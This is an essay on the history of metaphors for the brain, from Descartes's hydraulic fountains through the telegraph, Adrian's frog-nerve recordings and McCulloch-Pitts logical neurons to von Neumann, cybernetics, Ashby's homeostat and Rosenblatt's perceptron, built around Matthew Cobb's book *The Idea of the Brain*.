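# Matthew Cobb on how the computer became a model of the brain

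## Cobb's argument, and the brain metaphors before the computer

The computer metaphor is the idea that the brain works like a computer, taking in information, processing it and producing output. It has shaped most theories of the brain since the 1950s. Before that, writers compared the brain and nerves to fountains, then the telegraph, then the telephone exchange. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist at the University of Manchester, tells the history of these comparisons in *The Idea of the Brain* (2020). According to American Scientist's *Making Sense of the Brain* (2020), he also suggests that the computer metaphor may no longer be useful.

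Cobb studies the sense of smell in fruit-fly maggots. Before *The Idea of the Brain*, he wrote histories of the search for the secret of human reproduction and of the work on DNA. According to Thony Christie's review, the first part of the book covers the past, from roughly the seventeenth century to about 1950, the second covers the seventy years since, and the third, which is short and admittedly speculative, looks ahead. The book's motto comes from the Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno, who wrote in 1669 that the brain is a machine and that the way to understand a machine is to take it apart.

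### Metaphor as a frame

Cobb thinks that comparing a nerve or a brain to a machine both helps and hampers scientists. The comparison gives them something definite to look for, but it also makes some possibilities hard to imagine. In an interview on the podcast Inner Cosmos, *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?* (2025), he called a metaphor a frame that people can hang facts on but cannot see outside.

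From this he concludes that historians should not explain old mistakes by supposing that people in the past were stupid. They were, he said, "amazingly smart" but knew less. The historian's job is to work out what they took for granted and why they could not reach the answer that now looks obvious. Cobb applies the same reasoning to today's neuroscientists, who are also clever but work within a framework whose limits they are badly placed to see.

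Ideas also travel from biology to engineering. In *Peak Brain*, his review of the book, the historian Henry Cowles (2020) credits Cobb with avoiding the simple story in which a new machine appears and a new theory of the brain follows. In the interview, Cobb gives the example of the battery. Around 1800, Alessandro Volta set out to copy the layered organ that electric fish use to give shocks, and built the first device to deliver a steady current. Experimenters then used that current to stimulate nerves.

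It is easy to document that writers compared the brain to the machines around them, but harder to show that a metaphor kept someone from an idea, because that requires knowing what the person would have thought without it. Cobb allows for exceptions to his thesis. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021), he sees no sign that the phrase "wiring diagram", meaning a map of which nerve cells connect to which, has limited anyone's thinking, since every biologist knows that nerve cells are not wires. A new technology also doesn't always make a useful metaphor. According to Cobb, Karl Pribram's 1969 proposal that memory works like a hologram brought little insight and attracted few followers.

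### Descartes's fountains

René Descartes based his model of the brain and nerves on the moving statues in French royal gardens, which ran on water pressure. In the *Treatise on the Human Being*, which he wrote in the early 1630s, the finest parts of the blood collect in the cavities of the brain as "animal spirits". They then pass through pores into the nerves and on to the muscles, whose shape they change. Descartes compared the nerves to the fountain's pipes, the muscles and tendons to its engines and springs, the spirits to its water, and the heart to the water's source. Objects that strike the senses are like visitors who step on a hidden flagstone and make a statue of Neptune come at them with his trident. The rational soul sits in the brain like the fountain keeper in the control pit, who can start, stop or redirect the flow.

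Descartes's account of the reflex explained how a body could move without any decision to move. In conversation, Cobb describes the reflex as pressure that runs up the nerve from a burnt foot to the brain and bounces back. The mechanism in the treatise is a little different. The stimulus tugs on a thread inside the nerve, the thread opens a pore in the brain, and spirits flow out to the muscle. In both versions, a physical stimulus produces the movement, and the soul need not take part.

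The model was so literal that people could test it. Within a few decades, Cobb says, experimenters had cut through a frog's nerve and seen no liquid spurt out. That result is evidence against water under pressure, but weaker evidence against Descartes's own description of the spirits as a very subtle wind or a pure flame, since a wind might escape unseen. The Dutch microscopist Jan Swammerdam found stronger evidence against the model when he touched the cut end of a nerve and the muscle contracted, although nothing could any longer flow to it from the brain.

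Swammerdam had no good replacement, though in the 1670s he suggested that whatever moves along a nerve might resemble the vibration that runs down a plank when somebody taps one end. Cobb thinks this idea was clever but useless, because nobody could say what to do with it next. Mechanical ideas like this lasted a long time without evidence. One survives in the everyday word "impression", which once meant a dent that a stimulus left in the brain.

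### The telegraph

Electricity eventually gave physiologists a better candidate for how nerves work. Eighteenth-century experimenters found that applying a charge to a frog's nerve makes the leg twitch. Cobb points out that acid does the same, so electricity might have been just another irritant that played no part in the body's normal working. Experiments that applied Volta's steady current to the heads of dead animals and, in London, to the body of a hanged murderer persuaded many people that nerves really were electrical.

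The telegraph arrived in the late 1830s, with a network that carried messages to a centre and orders back out. People compared the nervous system to a telegraph, and the telegraph to the nervous system of the country, with London as its brain. The English inventor Alfred Smee took the comparison literally, writing in 1850 that what an animal sees, feels or hears "is telegraphed to the brain". Undark's review of the book describes his theory that the brain was made of hundreds of thousands of tiny batteries, his plans for a thinking machine of metal plates and hinges, and his sensible proposal to send a view of St Paul's from London to Edinburgh. Cobb admires Smee's drawings, which remind computational neuroscientists of a modern neural network, but after trying to follow the reasoning he concludes that Smee was "basically bonkers".

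The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz used the same comparison more carefully. In 1863 he observed that a telegraph wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at its end, and that the effects of nerves likewise depend on what they connect to. Cobb reads this as an argument that all nerves carry one kind of signal and that seeing differs from hearing because the brain interprets the signal differently. The philosopher of science Justin Garson (2015), in *The Birth of Information in the Brain*, warns against reading modern ideas into Helmholtz. Some historians think the main point of the analogy was that one cause can have many effects, and Garson finds no sign that Helmholtz thought of the nerve signal as a code, with a systematic match between patterns in the nerve and events outside. Helmholtz did write elsewhere of nerves bringing messages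 to a "ruling center", so he already had the idea that nerves communicate.

The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal was the telegraph metaphor's most telling critic, but he also made good use of it. Late in the nineteenth century he argued that nervous tissue consists of separate cells, now called neurons, while his rival Camillo Golgi held that it was one continuous net. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, but Cajal's view won and remains the basis of neuroscience. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and one long output fibre, the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse, where chemicals usually carry the signal across. The nerve impulse, also known as an action potential or spike, is a brief electrical change that travels along the axon and lasts a few thousandths of a second at any one point. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons,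 according to the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh (2020) in *The mysteries of the brain*.

Cajal described a single neuron as a piece of telegraph equipment, with one part for receiving currents, one for transmitting them and one for distributing them. But he thought the comparison failed for the brain as a whole. In 1894 he wrote that a telegraph network is a rigid grid that cannot gain new lines or nodes, whereas the brain is malleable and improves with mental exercise, especially while it is developing. Neuroscientists now call the nervous system's capacity to change its connections plasticity. Cajal objected to the telegraph comparison because it left out this capacity, whereas the case against Descartes relied on evidence from cutting nerves.

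### The telephone exchange

The telephone exchange, a newer machine, answered part of this complaint. Telephones in an early exchange had no permanent connections to one another, but an operator could temporarily connect any two by plugging a wire into both lines. The French philosopher Henri Bergson wrote that the brain is "no more than a kind of central telephonic exchange", whose work is to allow communication or to delay it. Unlike the telegraph, this comparison explains how the same stimulus can lead to different actions on different occasions.

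Cobb objects that a switchboard does not contain even simple feedback loops, in which the result of an action corrects the next action. A hand reaching for a cup adjusts its course as it goes, but an exchange only routes calls and does not adjust to how they turn out. Biologists were also learning things about the junctions between neurons that did not fit the metaphor. In a passage that Undark quotes from the book, Cobb writes that the "switches" in a brain did not work like those in electrical equipment. Still, the metaphor persisted, and Cobb notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene wrote of a "dense switchboard of cortical neurons" as late as 2014.

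### Adrian's frog

The telegraph and the exchange are metaphors for where signals go. The Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian did more than anyone to work out what the signals consist of. Cobb credits him with showing that a spike is either on or off, and thinks he is unjustly forgotten outside his field.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932), Adrian shares that credit with older colleagues. Physiologists knew that a stronger shock to a nerve produces a larger electrical wave. But a nerve is a bundle of many fibres, so either each fibre responds more strongly or more fibres respond. The physiologist Gotch noticed that the wave lasts equally long whether the shock is strong or weak, and guessed that each fibre always gives its full response. Keith Lucas, Adrian's teacher, then took a strip of muscle with only a few fibres in it and raised the stimulus gradually.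 The contraction grew in sudden jumps, and there were never more jumps than fibres. Muscle fibres were therefore all-or-none, meaning that each contracted fully or not at all. The evidence for nerve fibres was still indirect, and it was weakest for sensory fibres, which carry signals towards the brain.

To settle it, Adrian needed to record from a single fibre, where the signal is a few millionths of a volt. Valve amplifiers, which had come into wide use for military radio in the First World War, made it possible to detect such a small signal. Adrian's could amplify a signal 5,000 times, according to the Nobel Foundation's biography of him. To isolate one fibre, he and Yngve Zotterman used a small frog muscle whose nerve contains fifteen to twenty-five fibres (Garson, 2003, *The Introduction of Information into Neurobiology*). They cut away strip after strip of the muscle while they stretched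 it and recorded from the nerve. The trace was a jumble at first, but on 3 November 1925, with nearly all the muscle gone, it settled into a regular series of identical waves. Several fibres were unlikely to fire in such perfect step, so Adrian concluded that he was recording from one.

With one fibre isolated, Adrian could vary the stimulus and see what changed. In Cobb's telling, he hung heavier and heavier weights on the muscle. The impulses did not get bigger, but they came more often. The Nobel lecture gives figures of about 10 a second at the start of a stretch and 50 or more as the stretch increased. This is a frequency code, in which the number of impulses per second signals the strength of the stimulus. Adrian found much the same in the fibres that run out to the muscles, where the rate climbs from 5 or 10 a second to 40 or 50 as a contraction gets stronger. The code has complications.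 The rate depends on the speed of a stretch as well as its length, it falls over time when the stimulus is steady, and a strong stimulus brings in neighbouring fibres. The basic finding has held up, though, and Bewick and Banks (2014), in *Mechanotransduction in the muscle spindle*, describe it as the way almost all neurons communicate over long distances.

Adrian's vocabulary changed too. Garson finds that he almost never wrote of "messages" or "information" in nerves before 1926, but did so regularly afterwards. Garson traces this partly to the amplifier, which the laboratory adopted from the interception of coded radio signals. The dates are consistent with this, but Garson also offers a plainer explanation: once Adrian could see the impulses in a single fibre, he could ask for the first time how their pattern matched the stimulus, which is a question about messages. If the amplifier did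 shape his thinking, it did so as a tool he worked with, which is a more direct influence than a comparison between the brain and a machine.

Adrian's results allowed two descriptions of a nerve. Over a few thousandths of a second, the signal is digital, because there is either an impulse or no impulse. Over a whole second, it is analogue, because the number of impulses rises and falls with the load on the muscle, as the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. Adrian compared sensory messages to "a succession of dots in the Morse Code". The comparison suggests a digital signal, but without dashes, only the number and spacing of the dots can vary. Garson observes that Adrian usually treated the separateness of the impulses as a limit on what a nerve could transmit, and found the meaning in their changes of rate. Cobb takes the same view. He told Inner Cosmos that each spike is digital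 "in the sense it's all or nothing", but that the nervous system responds to how many arrive in a second, and perhaps to how they are grouped.

Later work made it harder to describe the whole brain as digital because, as Garson notes, many of the neurons that link other neurons produce no all-or-none impulses and signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly. In the 1930s, however, the best recordings available were of long fibres that either fired or did not.

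## Logical neurons, Turing's machine and von Neumann's computer

A nerve fibre that either fires or doesn't resembles a statement that is either true or false. In 1943 the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts built a theory of the nervous system on this resemblance. Two years later John von Neumann used their imaginary nerve cells to describe an electronic computer, and Cobb concludes that people modelled the computer on the brain before they did the reverse. McCulloch and Pitts had borrowed from Alan Turing, who worked out in 1936 what it means to calculate something step by step.

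### Turing's universal machine

Turing, then a research fellow at Cambridge, was trying to answer the mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether a procedure exists that can decide if any given mathematical assertion is provable. He first had to say exactly what counts as a procedure. A "computer" in those days was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing asked what such a person does with pencil and paper. At each moment the person looks at a symbol and is in one of a limited number of "states of mind". The symbol and the state alone determine what the person writes, where they look next and which state they enter.

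A Turing machine does the same on a tape divided into squares. To add 2 and 3, for example, the tape can start with two 1s, a 0 and three more 1s. The machine moves right until it reaches the 0 and changes it to a 1. It then continues past the last 1, steps back and erases it, which leaves five 1s. A table of rules for three states is enough, and the rules do not refer to numbers.

This machine can only add. But its table of rules is finite, so it can be written in symbols on a tape. Turing's universal machine takes such a table as input along with the data, looks up the right rule at each step and carries it out, so it can do the work of any other such machine. Turing then proved that there are precisely stated questions that no machine of this kind can answer, and that the procedure Hilbert asked about does not exist. According to Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the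 British Cyberneticians*, Turing explicitly compared the machine's operation to human thought. But he was comparing it with a person calculating, and the 1936 paper contains no theory of nerve cells.

### Neurons that do logic

The historian Tara Abraham recounts in *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002) that in the 1920s McCulloch was searching for the smallest part of the mind, a "psychon", or mental event so simple that it either happens or does not. Around 1929 he realised that the all-or-none impulse of a neuron might be this event. He lacked the mathematics to go further until he met Pitts in Chicago in 1942. Pitts, who was less than half his age, had been reading Leibniz on logical machines, and the two wondered whether the nervous system might be a Turing machine.

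McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began with five assumptions:

1. The activity of a neuron is all-or-none.
2. A neuron fires only if a fixed number of its synapses are active within a very short time, less than a quarter of a millisecond. This number, the threshold, does not depend on what the neuron did before or on where the synapses are.
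3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, which is more than half a millisecond.
4. One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop the neuron from firing.
5. The structure of the network does not change.

Textbooks now call a unit that obeys these assumptions a McCulloch-Pitts neuron. Time advances in steps of one synaptic delay. The unit fires at step t + 1 if and only if at least θ excitatory synapses and no inhibitory synapses are active at step t, where θ is the unit's threshold.

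In the paper's drawings, every unit has a threshold of 2, and the wiring determines which logical operation it performs. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C. If each has one excitatory synapse on C, C fires only when both A and B fire, which gives AND. If each has two, C fires when either does, which gives OR. If A has two excitatory synapses and B has an inhibitory one, C fires when A fires and B does not. The table shows the excitatory total in each case and whether C fires one step later.

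| A | B | AND | OR | A but not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 0, silent | 0, silent | 0, silent |
| fires | silent | 1, silent | 2, fires | 2, fires |
| silent | fires | 1, silent | 2, fires | 0, silent |
| fires | fires | 2, fires | 4, fires | 2, but B blocks it |

No unit computes plain "not B", because a neuron with no active input never fires. McCulloch and Pitts proved that, with that one restriction, a network without loops can represent any statement that combines these operations and refers to inputs a fixed number of steps ago.

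McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. They gave their network a "heat" neuron that fires if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago, and a "cold" neuron that fires if the receptor was active at both of the last two steps. A touch of cold at step 1 alone makes the heat neuron fire at step 4. If the cold continues, the cold neuron starts to fire at step 3 and the heat neuron stays silent for as long as the cold lasts. They pointed out that other networks could also reproduce the illusion, so the example shows one way a nervous system might produce it but doesn't establish how a real one does.

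Loops give a network a memory. If neuron A excites neuron B and B excites A, one impulse can go round indefinitely, leaving a record that something happened but not when. McCulloch and Pitts also used loops to imitate learning. A loop that starts when two events coincide, and then stays active, has the same effect on later behaviour as a new synapse.

Near the end of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts stated that a network with a tape, and with the means to scan and move it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. A network with loops but no tape can compute only some of them, because n units have at most 2ⁿ patterns of firing. Without new input, ten units must therefore start to repeat themselves within 1,024 steps, whereas a Turing machine can always use more tape. Husbands and Holland write that this part of the paper was aimed at proving the equivalence, but McCulloch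 and Pitts called the result "easily shown" and printed no proof. In 1948 McCulloch said that he and Pitts thought they had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine".

McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning changes real neurons and that thresholds vary continuously. When they replaced a changeable network with an equivalent fixed one, they insisted that they did not consider the formal equivalence "a factual explanation". Abraham therefore reads their networks as possible and useful idealisations, which they never offered as descriptions of known anatomy. This is fair to the body of the paper, but in the much bolder conclusion they wrote that the main features of mental activity are "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology", and that a complete specification of the network would give psychology everything it could achieve.

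### The EDVAC report

Von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, became interested in computers because the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos needed more calculations than it could do. In 1944 he heard by chance about the ENIAC, an electronic calculator that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were building. When he visited, its design was complete and work was just beginning on a successor, the EDVAC. This was to be a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. In June 1945 he described the EDVAC's logical design in the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*.

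In the report, von Neumann compares the machine's parts with associative, sensory and motor neurons. He cites McCulloch and Pitts, follows them in ignoring the more complicated behaviour of real neurons, and observes that vacuum tubes can imitate the simplified kind. He drew his circuits with these idealised units, partly to work out the logic before dealing with the radio engineering. The units suit arithmetic well. When a machine adds two binary numbers, each column contains two digits and perhaps a carry from the column before. The column produces a new carry if at least two of these three are 1, and a single unit with a threshold of 2 can detect that.

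In the version Cobb told Inner Cosmos, von Neumann made a sales pitch to the American government in 1945. He asked for vast sums to build a computer like the brain, and said he knew how the brain was wired up because McCulloch and Pitts had worked it out. Cobb said that every computer in the world now has the resulting architecture. He also misremembered the title of the 1943 paper, which appears in the transcript as "the Imminent Logic of the Nervous System", though "Imminent" may be a transcription error. In the real title, the ideas are immanent in nervous activity and the logic belongs to the calculus that describes them, whereas Cobb's wording puts the logic in the nervous system itself.

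The report was also less of a pitch than he suggests. It was an internal document for a project that the army was already paying for, and the engineers had started without any theory of the brain. Von Neumann took from McCulloch and Pitts a way to describe switching elements and combine them. Engineers had another source for this in Claude Shannon, who, as Abraham notes, had shown independently in 1938 that the same logic describes electrical switching circuits. The 1943 paper contains neither of the features that people now call von Neumann architecture, a separate memory that holds both instructions and data and a central unit that works through the instructions in order. A McCulloch-Pitts network has no separate memory, and all its units can act at once.

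Writers on the history of computing disagree about where the modern computer came from, partly because they mean different things by the term. *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, by the neuroscientists Olshausen and Hillar, comes closest to Cobb's view, tracing both digital computers and artificial neural networks back to McCulloch and Pitts. The Institute for Advanced Study's *An Artificially Created Universe* presents the machine that von Neumann began to build at Princeton in late 1945 as the physical realisation of Turing's universal machine. An article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, traces computer architecture to the engineering projects of the 1940s and gives theoretical computer science, including Turing's paper, separate roots. It adds that early builders relied less on the 1945 report than on lectures and reports from the following year.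 Cobb is right that a theory of the brain helped von Neumann describe the first stored-program design, but the evidence that it determined the design is much weaker.

### Turing and Shannon on thinking machines

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described random networks of simple on-off units, compared them to the cortex of an infant, and suggested that training could organise them. His units look much like those of McCulloch and Pitts, but Husbands and Holland point out that he did not cite their paper. Whether it influenced him is still an open question.

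In his better-known argument, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years the average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He warned against making much of the fact that computers and nerves are both electrical, since Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century. He also accepted that the nervous system is not a machine with discrete states, but thought this did not matter, because a digital computer could imitate a continuous system well enough that the questioner would not notice. This version of the computer metaphor compares what a brain and a computer can do, so evidence about how neurons connect hardly affects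 it.

Shannon later recalled that he and Turing used to discuss whether a computer could simulate the whole human brain. "And it seemed easier then than it does now maybe", he said in a remark Cowles quotes. Cowles dates these conversations to before the Second World War, but the two men met in 1943, when Turing visited Bell Laboratories in New York. Cowles thinks the computer metaphor made some tasks look easy and hid others. Shannon's remark fits this view, though people often underestimate a new problem whatever metaphor they use.

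### *The Computer and the Brain*

Von Neumann returned to the comparison in lectures he wrote for Yale University in 1956 and left unfinished when he died the next year. He begins *The Computer & the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958) by observing that the nervous system is "prima facie digital" because its impulses are all-or-none, though most of the rest of the book complicates this.

Von Neumann first compared the components. In the figures that *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) collects from the book, a brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons and a machine about 10⁴ active parts. A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to act, and a machine part about a thousandth of a millisecond. A neuron also uses about a hundred-thousandth as much energy as a machine part. If every component acted as often as it could, the brain would still perform about 2 × 10¹² actions a second and the machine 10¹⁰. The machine's actual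 disadvantage is larger, because neurons work in parallel, while the machine does one thing after another and most of its parts are waiting at any moment. He used this difference to explain why brains can solve some problems faster than machines with much quicker parts.

Precision was a harder problem. Digital machines of the 1950s typically worked to twelve decimal digits, although the data in most practical problems were accurate to only three or four. They needed the extra digits because errors grow during a long calculation. Von Neumann calculated that if each of 425 successive operations enlarges an error by only 5 per cent, the error ends up about a billion times larger. Nerves are far less precise. A nerve using a frequency code needs about a hundred impulses to signal a number to one part in a hundred. At the rate Adrian recorded, 50 impulses a second, that takes two seconds.

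A brain that calculated the way a machine does would therefore need precision that its nerves cannot supply. Von Neumann said this conclusion was worth working out because of its "absolute implausibility". He inferred that the brain must use much shorter chains of arithmetic than a computer, and that its messages are statistical, with meaning carried by the average rate of impulses and perhaps by other regularities. He also thought that signals change repeatedly from digital to analogue and back. Impulses make a muscle contract or a gland release a chemical, both in varying degrees, and receptors that detect the result send new impulses.

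His estimate of the brain's memory was much more speculative. He supposed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in about 14 yes-or-no impressions a second, that a life lasts 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, and that the brain never truly forgets anything:

14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

In 1950 Turing had quoted estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and said he favoured the lower ones. Neither man knew how the brain stores a memory, and their figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred thousand, largely because von Neumann counted all the input the brain might receive and assumed that it keeps everything.

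At the end of the book, von Neumann suggested that our logic and mathematics might be products of history, like Greek and Sanskrit, and that other forms might have served as well. They might be a secondary language built on a different one that the nervous system uses. If so, a theory that describes neurons in the notation of logic, as McCulloch and Pitts's did, might miss how the brain works.

Readers have interpreted the book in opposite ways. In a foreword to the 2012 edition, the inventor Ray Kurzweil credits von Neumann with defining the "essential equivalence" of brain and computer. The media historian Benjamin Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, argues that von Neumann resisted the analogy and spent most of the book on the differences. The text supports Peters on how brains and computers are organised. Kurzweil relies on Turing's result that one universal machine can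 imitate another. That result would make brains and computers equivalent only in what they can compute, and only if the brain does nothing that a Turing machine cannot. Peters also suggests that a wish to outlive his body drew the dying von Neumann to the comparison, but this is hard to check.

### "Brilliant" and "complete rubbish"

Cobb thinks that McCulloch and Pitts found something important in their 1943 theory, but that it had little to do with neuroscience. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), he calls the theory "complete rubbish" and says that nervous systems are not wired up like that at all. A few months later he told Inner Cosmos that it was "a brilliant idea", but repeated that the wiring was wrong.

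Cobb's evidence in Quanta Magazine is a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, which signals that the body has stretched too far. The number of connections is compatible with the McCulloch-Pitts model, in which a neuron can have any number of inputs. The way the neuron signals is a better objection to the model. Like the stretch fibres in Adrian's frog, it uses a frequency code, whereas McCulloch and Pitts treated each firing as a statement that is true or false. Other on-off units could count the impulses, but a single impulse would then mean very little.

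A defender can reply that an idealisation does not have to be anatomically true to be useful, just as physicists learn a great deal from frictionless planes. McCulloch and Pitts offered their calculus partly as a tool for designing hypothetical networks, and engineers have used it that way ever since. McCulloch and Pitts also tested some of their simplifications. They proved that if an inhibitory synapse only raises the threshold instead of blocking the neuron, a suitably altered network can still do everything the original could, though perhaps not in the same time. They proved similar results for neurons that tire after firing and for synapses that change with experience.

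However, they never relaxed the all-or-none assumption. Every unit in these proofs is either on or off, so the results do not cover the many neurons that signal with smoothly varying voltages. A large enough network of on-off units can approximate a smooth signal as closely as anyone wants, and so could imitate a brain. But this would not show that the brain is digital, just as a digital recording of a violin does not show that the violin is digital.

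## Feedback and learning in machines, from cybernetics to the perceptron

In 1943, the year McCulloch and Pitts published their logical neurons, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain holds a small-scale model of the world and uses it to predict what will happen. His short book *The Nature of Explanation* described thinking as three steps. The brain translates an outside process into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation or an action. Craik compared this with designing the liner Queen Mary by testing a model in a tank, which was cheaper and more convenient than experimenting with a full-size ship. A person thinking about a bridge can likewise reject a bad design without building it and sending a train across.

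Cobb told Inner Cosmos that this idea is "astonishingly powerful", because the model contains possible actions as well as a picture of the world. A hungry person can predict that a trip to the cake shop will produce a cream bun and a trip to the bookshop will not. Cobb traces the idea back to Helmholtz's view that the brain interprets its signals. For example, pressing on a closed eye produces colours because the brain interprets activity in the optic nerve as light. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb defines the computer metaphor in terms of a brain that computes to model the present and predict the consequences of actions. The idea of modelling and prediction is Craik's, and it doesn't depend on whether nerve signals are digital.

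Craik died at 31 in a traffic accident on the last day of the war in Europe. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club*, call him a largely forgotten influence on American cybernetics and note that both McCulloch and Wiener quoted him with approval. But Collins (2012), in *An asymmetric relationship*, asks whether McCulloch's high regard for Craik affected McCulloch's own work. Craik did not explain how nerve cells could build a model of anything.

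### Wiener and feedback

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became interested in the brain through another problem of prediction. In *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, Wiener (1961) recalls his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Aeroplanes had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to calculate this position from the plane's past course. Since people flew the planes and usually pointed the guns, the two men also needed to know how people control their movements. They concluded that much voluntary movement depends on feedback, the self-correction that a telephone exchange lacks.

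Feedback is negative when the correction works against the error. Suppose a hand is 8 centimetres to the left of a pencil, and each correction removes half of the remaining error. The error goes 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, and the hand settles on the pencil. In general, if each correction is k times the error, then

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

With k = 0.5, the error halves at each step. With k = 2.5, the correction is too strong, and the error goes 8, −12, 18, −27. A minus sign means the hand is to the right of the pencil. The error shrinks for any k between 0 and 2, and the swings grow for any k above 2.

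Delay can make a correction rule that works well fail. With k = 1 and up-to-date information, a single correction removes the whole error. If the information is always one step old, the same rule produces errors of 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8 and so on for ever. Wiener knew that a ship's steering engine can swing its rudder more and more wildly in this way until it breaks down.

Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The opposite failure occurs in patients whose syphilis has destroyed their sense of where their limbs are, who cannot pick up a pencil unless they watch what they are doing. These disorders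 are good evidence that reaching depends on feedback, though they reveal little about how neurons calculate the correction.

McCulloch and Pitts had put loops inside their networks, mainly to give them a memory. Wiener's loop runs from the nervous system into the muscles and back through the senses, so nobody can explain the movement by studying the nervous system alone. It also carries the size of the error, whereas a logical neuron signals only yes or no. Enough logical neurons could do the arithmetic for such a loop, so feedback did not extend what McCulloch and Pitts's networks could compute. But it made purpose respectable in a theory of machines, because a goal became the state in which the error is zero.

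In this case the ideas travelled from engineering to biology. Wiener's account also counts against Cobb's view that the computer began as a copy of the brain. In 1940, three years before the McCulloch-Pitts paper, Wiener sent the engineer Vannevar Bush a proposal for an electronic, binary calculating machine that would run without human intervention and have an erasable memory. Wiener said these ideas were already current.

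### Ashby's homeostat

An ordinary feedback device works only if somebody has connected it correctly. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that would correct its own connections. According to ashby.info, Turing advised him in November 1946 to experiment on the ACE, a computer still being designed, "instead of building a special machine". This was natural advice from the inventor of the universal machine, but Ashby built his device anyway. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* dates its completion to March 1948.

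Ashby describes the homeostat in detail in *Design for a Brain*. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that moves a wire through a trough of water with a voltage across it. The further the magnet turns from the centre, the more current the unit sends to the other three. The currents it receives from them flow through coils and push its own magnet one way or the other. If the units are suitably connected, a nudge to any magnet sets off movements that bring all four back to the centre; otherwise, the magnets keep moving outwards until they reach the sides.

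A second loop deals with the runaways. Each unit has a switch with 25 positions that each give the incoming current a different strength or direction. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. The switch does not move while the magnet stays near the centre. Once the magnet swings out by about 45 degrees, the switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

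In one test, Ashby reversed a connection so that a unit pushed its own magnet away from the centre. The first new switch position happened to cure the fault. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three useless positions before the fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The machine reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but it became unstable when he removed the fibre.

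Ashby even trained the homeostat. He pushed magnet 1, and if magnet 2 moved in the same direction, he "punished" the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position. After two punishments magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it continued to do so in later tests. Ashby contrasted the homeostat with an aeroplane's autopilot. An autopilot connected backwards will roll the plane further and further over, whereas a homeostat would change its own settings until the plane levelled out.

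Wiener called Ashby's principle "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day", according to Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*. Ashby himself argued that any animal that adapts by trial and error must work on this principle. But his definition of trial and error assumes that each new trial is no better than the last, "only different". This is a slow way to learn. If a hundred units each have two possible settings, and only one full combination works, a random search takes about 10³⁰ tries on average.

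Ashby presented the homeostat in 1952 at the ninth of the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings where McCulloch, Wiener and others discussed cybernetics with psychologists and anthropologists. In Britain, the neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club in 1949. It met over beer in a London hospital basement, excluded professors, and admitted only people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Turing and Ashby were members, and McCulloch spoke at the first meeting. Husbands and Holland found the words "No Craik", underlined three times, in Bates's notes for that evening.

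Members of the club disagreed about the computer metaphor from the start. The physicist Donald MacKay, who had worked on analogue computing during the war, recalled being convinced in the late 1940s that "the brain, whatever it was, was not a digital computer". He did not think it was an ordinary analogue computer either, and he took up brain research partly to find out what else it could be.

### The perceptron

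An error in the homeostat meant only that something had to change. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, used errors to work out which connections to change and in which direction. His perceptron is a network of artificial neurons that learns by changing its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's signal affects the next. In July 1958 the US Navy, which was paying for the research, demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. After 50 trials it could tell cards with a mark on the left from cards with a mark on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron's successors to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence.

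In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb quotes Rosenblatt as arguing in 1958 that someone who understood the brain's "wiring diagram" could in principle discover exactly what an organism remembers. But in his paper, Rosenblatt was describing a consequence of a theory he went on to reject. He suspected that the brain never stores images of what it senses, and that a memory consists of new connections that make some responses more likely than others.

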